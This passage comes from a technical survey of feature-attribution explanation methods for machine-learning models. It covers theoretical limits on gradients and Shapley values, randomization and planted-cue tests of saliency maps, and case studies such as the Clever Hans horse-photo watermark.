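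s·h, give or take M·h²/2.

The sign of the gradient therefore correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for any change smaller than 2|s|/M. If the slope s is 0.1 and the curvature is at most M = 10, the sign is right for changes below 0.02. The vector contains s but not M, so a user who sees only the vector can't tell how large a change this guarantee covers.

The same bound shows when a complete method must get the direction right. If the input lies a distance d above the baseline, the importance φ of a single feature is s·d, give or take M·d²/2. It must have the same sign as the slope whenever |φ| is greater than M·d²/2. In the example φ and d are both 1, so a curvature below 2 would be enough. Model g has a sharp corner at its peak, and any smoothed version that still falls at the input must have a curvature above 2 somewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that limiting the slope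 alone doesn't solve the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The slope of g, for example, never exceeds 4, yet the importance has the wrong sign.

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline both assign each feature its weight times its difference from the baseline. A user who knows the baseline can divide by that difference to recover the weight of every feature that differs from it. If all the features differ, the prediction at the input then gives the intercept, and the user has the whole model.

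A vector that describes the model correctly can still mislead a user about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results on suppressor variables, which receive importance despite having no statistical association with the label. For example, suppose one sensor reads the true signal plus some interference, and a second sensor reads only the interference. The best linear model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor has a weight of −1, even though its reading alone is unrelated to the signal. Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the second sensor importance, which is correct as a description of the model. But a scientist who read the vector as a list of features associated with the label would be wrong, even for a linear model.

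### Explanations that narrow down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem starts with a particular question about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether an explanation reduces the user's uncertainty about the model at all.

Günther and colleagues start with a set F of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. This might be every decision tree with at most three levels, or every differentiable function. The prediction at the input x₀ narrows the set to functions with that output at x₀. The explanation narrows it again, to functions that would have got the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone.

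Their measure of complexity is a standard one from learning theory, Rademacher complexity. Draw n inputs at random, give each a random label σ of +1 or −1, and see how well the best function in the set can match the labels:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A single function scores 0 because random labels agree and disagree with it equally often. A set of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 scores 1 if it can match every possible labeling.

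An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model, but under this definition it isn't informative, because it rules out nothing. A plausible story invented without looking at the model isn't informative either.

A small calculation shows how curvature affects a gradient explanation. Let x be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, let the input be ½, and suppose the user knows that the slope is always between −2 and 2. With n = 1, the complexity is 0.5 once the user has seen the prediction. The user then learns that the gradient at the input is 0.

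| Greatest curvature the user considers possible | Complexity after learning the gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.5 |

Günther and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, gradients are informative for linear functions and for functions with bounded slope and curvature, but not for the set of all differentiable functions. The gradient fully describes how a linear function changes, but a user learns nothing from it about a function whose curvature has no limit.

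The proof of the negative result starts with the function that best matches the random labels. The randomly drawn inputs will practically never include x₀, so a small region around x₀ contains none of them. We can bend the function inside that region until its slope at x₀ equals the reported gradient. This does not change its values at the drawn inputs, so it matches the labels as well as before, and learning the gradient has not reduced the complexity.

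Even a nearly linear model can have this problem. The function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the whole family of such slightly wavy lines, so a developer's promise that a model is roughly linear isn't enough to make its gradients informative.

Shapley values can be uninformative about a model even though they draw on outputs far from the input. Ten features give ten Shapley values, which depend on 1,023 unknown averages, one for each way of holding some of the features fixed. Günther and colleagues prove that the common version, which fills in missing features from the data as a whole, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. At a given input, the values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at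 least one exact feature value with the input. With continuous data, a random case almost never shares one. So a deep enough tree can match any labels on the random cases and still produce the required Shapley values.

If the depth is capped, Shapley values become informative, at least when n is large. The proof relies on completeness, which means that the importances add up to the prediction minus the average output. A user who has the prediction and the vector can therefore work out the average. The user learns rather little about the individual case from this, because the average is the same for every input and the developer could publish it once. The proof does not use the way the method divides credit between the features, which is the part that users look at.

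Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions carry no "tangible information" unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This is too strong for the gradient, which by definition gives the correct slope at the input even when it is uninformative in their sense. Their measure depends on how the model classifies randomly drawn inputs, so it bears most directly on what the vector reveals about other cases. They anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only concern one decision, and reply that every practical method probes the model at other points, so its results should constrain the model there. A more practical reply is that nobody can change a feature by an infinitely small amount. A loan applicant, for example, needs the slope to hold over at least the next few hundred pounds of income.

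However, the definition counts an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity at all, so in the table a drop from 0.5 to 0.45 is enough. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries or how much a user needs.

Along with the gradient, the developer could report a radius around the input and guarantee that within it the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate. This extended explanation is provably informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes. A guarantee about a region also makes recourse advice more useful. If a developer can show that an altered input is the nearest one with a different decision, the user learns that every closer input gets the same decision as before. Practical software usually just searches for some nearby input with a different decision, which tells the user almost nothing about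 the inputs in between.

### Do these proofs apply to trained networks?

All these results allow the model to be any member of a large set, including models that no one would train. A practitioner may reasonably suspect that g and the wavy line are atypical, and that training on real data produces better-behaved functions. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training might add helpful structure.

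Functions shaped like g are common. The probability of *versicolor*, for example, peaks between the petal sizes of the other two irises. The probability of any class that lies between two others along some feature tends to peak this way. So does the probability of a good outcome when the middle range of a feature is healthiest, as with blood pressure or dosage. The wavy line is harder to defend as realistic, although researchers have often found noisy input gradients in ordinary image networks.

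Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, in which the model is drawn at random instead of being the least favourable choice. The sign of a feature's importance is still an unreliable guide to the direction of its effect, so the failure doesn't depend on a few unusual functions. But a trained network isn't a random draw, and only experiments can show whether the result holds for trained networks.

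The experiments used networks trained on several data sets to test the methods on two tasks. One was recourse, which depends on knowing the direction in which to change a feature. The other was detecting whether the network relied on a shortcut feature. In some comparisons, simple methods that examine only the input's surroundings, such as the gradient, did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In others, every method was close to chance.

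These networks came from standard training and were not built to defeat the methods, so the results are good evidence that ordinary training does not reliably remove the problem. They are less useful for predicting how often a vector will mislead about another network, because they varied between settings. The gradient also failed in some cases, so it can't be assumed to be the safe choice. It can give the exact slope at the input and still be a poor guide over the distance that matters for the task.

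Developers can also train for the structure that the positive results require. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that are accurate despite low curvature, and the finding that networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image often have gradients that people can interpret. Both fit the theory, and they also show that the worst-case objection could succeed for a particular model, but only if someone measured or limited its curvature near the input instead of assuming that training had kept it low.

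A lender or employer with something to hide may choose a model because its explanations look harmless, so the worst case matters even if honest training would rarely produce a misleading model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study a scheme in which an auditor or a group of users pools the decisions and explanations they have received and checks whether these are consistent with one another. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this requires.

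### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model on inputs that help answer it. For f and g, one extra run at x = 1.1 is enough. A question about a range of changes takes more runs. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score for applicants like this one. It can generate similar applicants at random, raise each one's income by a random amount within the range, run the model before and after, and count how often the score goes up.

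If the bank makes 2,000 such checks for each of ten features, at two evaluations per check, it needs 40,000 evaluations. Exact Shapley values for ten features and one baseline take 1,024 evaluations, and Integrated Gradients takes at most a few hundred gradients, so direct querying takes more computation. But its answer has a known margin of error. With 2,000 independent random checks, the estimated share of cases in which the score rises is within about three percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. This holds for any model, because the margin depends on the number of checks and not on the model's shape.

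The result can still be one number per feature, and a bank could draw it as the same bar chart, but each bar has a definite meaning, such as "the score rises in 83% of these cases". The bank has to choose which applicants count as similar and how large the changes may be, and an unrealistic choice produces the same kind of impossible cases that cause problems for Shapley values. Querying also requires access to the model, which an applicant with a refusal letter normally doesn't have, so she depends on the bank to ask the right question.

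The user's question also helps determine which method to use. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight common methods, including LIME, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and an estimator of Shapley values, all fit a simple approximation to the model. They differ only in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure the error. A user who cares about income changes of up to 10% therefore needs a method that fits the approximation over roughly that range. The gradient uses too narrow a range, and a method with a distant baseline uses one that is too wide.

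### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

So far the user has been trying to infer what one fixed model does. Some users also want to conclude that income matters more than debt for loans in general, not just in this copy of the model. Caraker and colleagues prove a limit on such conclusions. They ask for three properties in a ranking of features by importance. A faithful ranking puts the feature that is more important in the given model first. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, without ties. This is unrelated to the sense of completeness in which the importance numbers add up.

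Suppose income matters more than debt in one model, but less than debt in another, equally good model. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above debt. If the ranking is also stable, it places income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which debt matters more. Caraker and colleagues have checked this proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

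Showing that such pairs of models exist is harder. Correlated features make them likely, because a model can get the same information from either one. In gradient boosting, which builds a model from a long sequence of small decision trees, whichever feature the first tree happens to use accounts for most of the shared signal and leaves little for the other. Lasso, a method for fitting linear models with few features, tends to keep one feature of a correlated group and drop the rest. A random forest, however, trains its trees independently, so the differences tend to average out. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank above the other, so two training runs disagree about their order half the time.

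Correlation alone doesn't guarantee unstable rankings, though some of the paper's wording suggests it does. In its credit example, the stated reasons for refusing a loan changed between models in 20% of cases at a correlation of 0.3, in none at 0.5 to 0.7, and in 28% at 0.9. In the middle range, one feature was important enough to stay ahead in every run. The formula for gradient boosting is also only a rough guide. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the model will use the dominant feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but in simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Unstable rankings are nonetheless common. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public data sets.

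Their theorem is about global importance, the average size of a feature's Shapley values over many cases. They argue in a remark that rankings for single inputs must be at least as unstable on average. This assumes that averaging over cases reduces the noise without changing the gap between the two features, which need not be true. In the triangle of Baehrens and colleagues, the two features tie overall, so retraining could easily reverse their global order. But along each short edge one feature matters far more than the other, so the local order there could stay the same in every run.

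The short proof carries over to a single input if two equally good models rank the features in opposite orders for that input. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment. *Signal or noise?* compared heatmaps from networks trained to classify electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The networks shared the same data and task and differed only in the random seed. All performed well, but the correlation between their heatmaps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task in which few parts of the recording should matter.

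The study counts the low correlation against the attribution methods, on the principle that equivalent models should get equivalent explanations. But two networks with the same accuracy can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of the signal, in which case they are not equivalent and their heatmaps should differ. A low correlation is strong evidence against using one network's heatmap to discover which part of a heartbeat indicates a disease, but much weaker evidence that the heatmap misdescribes that network.

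Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models and averaging their importances, but the same distinction limits this remedy. Averaging gives interchangeable features equal importance, so the bank can report income and debt as joint reasons. The result is a stable estimate of what models trained on these data tend to use. But an applicant who asks why she was refused wants to know about the one model that scored her, which may have relied almost entirely on her debt.

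## Tests on models with known or scrambled reasoning

A trained network comes with no record of which parts of the input it relied on, so when two heatmaps of the same electrocardiogram disagree, researchers have no correct answer to check them against. For years they mostly judged new methods by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that the paper introducing SmoothGrad did this openly, for lack of a known answer. But a heatmap that looks wrong can be correct, for example if it highlights the grass around a dog and the network used the grass.

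Researchers test explanations on networks whose reasoning they partly know. They scramble a network and check whether its heatmap changes, or force it to use a cue they have planted. Some have set a network's weights by hand.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap explaining a network should at least change if the network loses everything it has learned. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In their second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

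The tests used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures stayed almost the same however many layers of the network were random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which makes the pictures crisp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these pictures by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

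For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed maps lost almost all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were randomized, but their absolute values stayed correlated. A viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods assign zero importance to pixels that match the baseline, which is usually black, so even random gradients produce a digit-shaped map for an image of a white digit on a black background.

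The output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, closely resembles a guided backpropagation map, even though the detector uses no network or training data. Edges in a photograph also tend to fall on the object, so a viewer can easily mistake them for the reason behind the classification.

Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the layout of the network, using a model with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this model, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient usually changes too, even if the filter's weights are random.

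### Objections to the randomization tests

A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and a random one could both produce maps that cover it. The similarity would then result from the task, not from a fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and extended it to the photographs, most of which show one centred object.

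Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a particular part of the image. In one, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, a rectangle or circle appeared beside some of the digits, and one network learned to classify the digit while a second learned to classify the added shape. A third task paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from the map for a random network, and the plain gradient did equally well.

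One such success refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. But for images that do show one centred object, the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. The result of a randomization test therefore applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first concerns how researchers measure similarity. A common index for two heatmaps A and B contains the factor

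(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the noise passes with an excellent score. In deep networks the plain gradient itself resembles noise, which may account for part of its success in 2018.

The second problem is that randomizing the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layers, trained or random, can make the lake affect the output. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other, both connect to a new unit through random weights. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's contribution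 exceeds it is only about 3%. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure when the upper layers are random, but this counts against the map in the test.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the 30 patches each method ranked highest in each of 1,000 photographs, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. It fell clearly further for guided backpropagation than for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomization tests. They conclude that randomization can show whether a map responds to the model at all, but can't rank the methods that do respond. This seems right, and it means the 2018 result is still useful for detecting maps that don't respond to the model.

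Hedström (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two fixes. One averages over many noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the score. The other measures whether the explanation becomes more complex once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

Researchers still use the original test, and its results vary. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. When only the final classifier was randomized, the Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, compared with 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 when the next block was randomized too, and fell to about 0.3 only after several more blocks were randomized. Some of this similarity is justified, since the lower layers still worked. But a map that hardly changes when the classifier is random can't show why the classifier chose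 one disease over another. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a correlation of about 1.00 for a method called SplitLRP after randomizing a network's last three layers, and treats the test as one of several diagnostics.

### Planting a cue

Randomization can reveal that a map ignores the model, but a map that changes may still be wrong. To check whether it highlights the right part of an image, a researcher has to know which part the network used. Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays. A researcher who adds such a stamp to every positive image in a data set still doesn't know whether the network uses it, because the network could rely on the tumours instead.

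Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, closed this loophole by spoiling the other evidence. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add the stamp according to the new label. A network that ignores the stamp can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, a network that ignored the stamp would be right only half the time, so one with 95% accuracy must be using it. The test measures the share of total absolute importance that falls within the altered region, which should be close to 100%.

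In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each using images with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers measured the share of importance that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP assigned to the altered regions. None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that scattered importance at random would have scored 40%.

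The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. A network can classify an image as negative because it has found no watermark, but an absence is hard to show in a heatmap. LIME, for example, can grey out a watermark but can't add a missing one. As accuracy rose during training, the networks must have relied more and more on the planted cue, yet the cue's share of importance clearly rose to match only with SHAP, and only for watermarks.

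This design can establish which region a network relies on, but not which pixels within it. A network may recognise a watermark from two letters, and a map that highlighted only those letters would score as well as one that covered the whole mark. The share of importance also doesn't measure what a person would notice. A small watermark that receives 69% of the importance will stand out, but the same 69% spread over a blurred half of the image may mean nothing to a viewer. These networks also depended almost completely on one cue, whereas a real network usually combines a shortcut with genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues examined such mixtures by raising r, which made the species informative again. SHAP's share for watermarks then fell as expected, but even SHAP did not follow the expected pattern for the other alterations.

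### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word counts when the network combines them and which many researchers interpret as importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

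In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of a review matched the label, and those in the first half were decoys. Over 11 training runs, the networks gave about 12% of their attention to the articles that decided the label and about 13% to the decoys, so a reader could not have told the two apart from the attention weights.

These experiments used small recurrent networks, a design older than today's large language models, and attention is only one way to score words. They are a good reason to check attention before reading it as importance, but they don't test gradients or Shapley values on a current model. A more recent benchmark, GECOBench (2025), uses text that controls for gender. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies in which methods gave importance to features outside the known answer.

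### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, doubted that designing the data is enough to establish what a network relies on. They trained a network on images where the intended answer depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge, so a heatmap that correctly left out the centre would have looked wrong when compared with the intended answer.

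In one test, researchers built a network that counts the pixels of each of several colours and picks the most common colour. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, which makes it comparable in size to a small trained network. Because the researchers chose the weights themselves, they know that every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally and that the background doesn't matter at all. They scored each importance map from 0 to 1 on how well it matched this known answer, and counted any score below 0.5 as a failure.

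Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background, a very dark grey (20 on a scale of 0 to 255) that a viewer could barely tell from black. Replacing patches of the image one at a time also failed with black and passed with the true background. LIME passed or failed depending on which program cut the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it showed where the evidence was but not reliably which colour it favoured. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that supported the chosen colour, the only kind it is designed to show.

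A failure here shows that the method can give a wrong answer about a known computation. A pass is much weaker evidence, because counting colours is unlike anything a trained image network does. Integrated Gradients also needed the right baseline to pass, and with a trained network the user would have had to guess it, because nobody can look up the true background of a real photograph.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

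Deletion tests need no planted cue, so researchers can run them on any model. They remove the features that a vector ranks highest, a few at a time, and plot the model's output. If the ranking is right, the output should drop quickly. In an insertion test, researchers start from a blurred image and restore the top-ranked pixels first, so the output should rise quickly if the ranking is right.

An image with missing pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because those pixels mattered. Zhang and colleagues could measure this effect because they knew the true ranking of the methods. They built one version of their colour counter that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as trained networks tend to do. The rank correlation between the deletion test's ranking and the true one was 0.61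 for the first version and 0.47 for the second. For the insertion test, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02, so its ranking of the methods on the second version was almost unrelated to the true one.

Deletion also gives misleading results when features can substitute for each other. In the earlier max(b, c) example, whichever feature the test deletes first looks useless.

A stricter version of the test deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy is lost. Because the new network has been trained on images with holes, the loss can't be blamed on their unfamiliarity. But the test now measures a different network, as Zhou and colleagues explain, and that network may reach the same accuracy in another way. The earlier loan model, for example, uses only income, but the postcode carries the same information.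 If income is deleted, a retrained model will use the postcode just as successfully, and the correct explanation of the original model would fail the test. Retraining measures whether the remaining features can replace the deleted ones, which is useful to know when collecting data but doesn't explain a prediction.

### Importance or visual salience?

Another drawback of planted cues is that some, such as watermarks, are easy to see. A method might highlight a watermark because the network uses it, or only because it is bright and has sharp edges. Clark and colleagues designed their February 2026 study to distinguish between these reasons.

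In one experiment, researchers made three versions of a data set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the label. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

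The networks learned different things. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. The confounded network reached 0.92 on data like its training data, but only 0.79 on the balanced data, where the watermark no longer helped. The balanced network scored about 0.89 on all three versions of the data.

They then applied five methods to each test image, with and without the watermark: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based estimate of SHAP values), deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. For comparison, they also applied an edge detector and treated the raw image as if it were a heatmap. They divided the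 average importance of a pixel in the watermark by that of a pixel in the whole image. A value of 1 means that watermark pixels are no more important than the image average.

If importance reflects information about the label, the watermark should score much higher for the confounded network than for the other two. If the methods respond to anything the network has to filter out, the watermark should also score high for the balanced network. If they respond to novelty, it should score high only for the network that had never seen a watermark. If they respond to salience, it should score high for all three. The table gives the results for images with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs.

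| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. Across all three networks, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had helped predict the class in training explained 2% to 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

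Next, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures were unchanged, and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present. The zero baseline may explain the reversal for Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, since the bright watermark's pixel values were now close to zero.

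A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and altered the lightness of each whole image. The network reached an AUROC of 0.97 when darkness indicated "animal" and brightness indicated "vehicle", but only 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to class. For four of the five methods, all except deconvolution, the share of importance given to lightness rose with the brightness of the test image, regardless of which data the network was trained on.

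Clark and colleagues infer that the importance scores depend mainly on the image and are largely independent of the model. The claim of independence goes too far. The training data explained between 8% and 31% of the variation across the three networks, mostly because the watermark's importance was highest for the network trained without watermarks. That high score may well be correct. This network's AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded images, so the unfamiliar mark did disturb its output. A vector that describes the model should reflect that disturbance, as it does for the sensor that reads only interference.

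The study also discarded the signs of the importance scores. A network that has learned to associate watermarks with dogs should count them in favour of "dog". Signed maps, which told networks apart in the 2018 tests, might have distinguished this network from the balanced one. The five methods did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 tests. The study used only one small network design and ran every method on its default settings, which Clark and colleagues defend as often being what the developers recommend.

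A bright watermark on an unsigned Integrated Gradients map is still almost no evidence of whether the network has learned to use it as a shortcut. The watermark scored 1.8 when the network had learned the shortcut and 1.7 when it hadn't. This result also casts doubt on earlier planted-feature tests that used conspicuous cues, and on a well-known heatmap of a photographer's watermark.

### Shortcuts the tester does not know about

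A developer who already suspects the watermark can measure its effect directly, without a heatmap, by running the network on the same images with and without the mark. Heatmaps would be more useful if they revealed shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but this is harder to test, because anyone who plants a cue knows what it is.

The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who varied how visible their alterations were, for example by changing the size of the watermark's lettering. SHAP was better at detecting large watermarks than small ones, but the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. A method that works best on conspicuous shortcuts is least useful for the ones people would overlook, which are the ones they most need help finding.

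Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, the developer train one that must use a known cue and check that the planned method highlights it. Given the 2026 study, this test alone looks insufficient. The developer should also train a model on data where the same cue is uninformative, and check that the two sets of heatmaps look different. Even then, a method that passes with one cue may fail with a subtler one.

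### Faithful to what?

The results of these tests conflict. Guided backpropagation fails one, passes a modified version of it and does well under deletion. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, see this as a sign that faithfulness is too broad a goal. Any heatmap leaves out most of what a network does, and users differ in which omissions they can accept. They list ten properties of these methods, from computing time to how much a map varies between runs. A radiologist they interviewed worried about methods such as LIME that can highlight slightly different areas each time, but a model developer welcomed the variation because it might reveal several reasons for the same prediction.

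The tests also differ in which question the map is supposed to answer. In the earlier example with min(a, 1), the gradient correctly gives a zero importance for small changes, but a deletion test would count that zero as an error. A deletion test also rewards a method for highlighting the interference sensor, but a scientist looking for features associated with the label would count that highlighting as an error. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find that existing measures mostly test answers to "Why Husky?" and neglect "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", although the two questions may call for different maps. They propose four new measures to fill this gap.

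The critique is sound when applied to the use of a single score for all purposes. But a method still fails if its map stays the same when the network is scrambled, because such a map can't be used to answer any question about what the network learned. Only experiments with people can show whether a higher faithfulness score helps them understand a model.

A more basic limitation is that a heatmap describes one input, while users often worry about inputs they haven't seen. The confounded cat-and-dog network worked well until the watermark no longer matched the class. Its heatmaps on familiar images gave hardly any warning of this problem, but a test set with watermarks spread evenly over cats and dogs revealed it, with AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.79. Even a perfect map of what the network uses would not show whether the link between watermark and label will last. Clark and colleagues note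 that some such links are stable enough for a network to rely on safely, as when a gene causes both a disease and a visible change in a scan.

A developer still has to think of building the balanced test set, and looking at a heatmap can give them the idea. An unreliable heatmap can serve this purpose, as long as the developer runs the test before believing the heatmap.

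## Case reports: faults and patterns found by inspecting explanations

Several times, researchers have noticed something unexpected about a model by inspecting importance vectors, then confirmed it with a further test. These cases are the best evidence that the vectors are useful, but the evidence is weaker in some of them because the fault had already shown up in the data or the test results.

### Toxic groups in a chemical model

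In the earliest case, a toxicity study, Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process to predict whether a compound is mutagenic (able to cause mutations in DNA). They had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and used counts of 142 chemical substructures as features. They trained the model on 2,000 compounds and computed the gradient for each of the other 4,512, on which the model had an AUROC of 0.84.

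Chemists had published lists of substructures that tend to make a compound mutagenic and of others that counteract them. Nine of the ten toxic groups among the features had mostly positive gradients, and all five detoxifying groups had mostly negative ones. The tenth toxic group had too few examples in the training data. In a ranking of all 142 features by average gradient, the nine toxic groups had a mean rank of 19 and the five detoxifying groups a mean rank of 138.

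An average over thousands of compounds is a global explanation, so this agreement is little evidence for the value of single vectors. The steroids are a better example. Almost all other compounds with an epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, had a positive gradient for that group, but almost all steroids with one had a gradient just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that an epoxide does not have its usual toxic effect in steroids, but a global ranking would list it as toxic for every compound.

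The published chemistry confirms that the model had learned a real pattern. The gradient is exact for this kind of model, so it needed no confirmation. But substructure counts are whole numbers, so to find out how adding an epoxide changes a prediction, a chemist would have to increase the count by one and run the model again.

It is less clear that browsing the vectors alone would have revealed the steroid pattern. Baehrens and colleagues had balanced the steroids between the training and test data, so they evidently already had this class in mind. They noticed that aliphatic nitrosamine, another toxic group, also seemed to matter less in steroids, a pattern they had not seen in the literature. They reported no laboratory test of it, so it could be a fact about steroids or a quirk of the model.

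### A tag in the corner of the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault that nobody had been looking for. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.) The researchers compared a deep network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier summarises small local patterns in the image and computes a weighted sum. Average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

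The network's LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the data and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

When they then removed the tag from the images, the older classifier no longer classified them as horses, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier's prediction changed to "horse". These edits were necessary because a conspicuous watermark can attract importance whether or not the model relies on it, as Clark and colleagues later showed.

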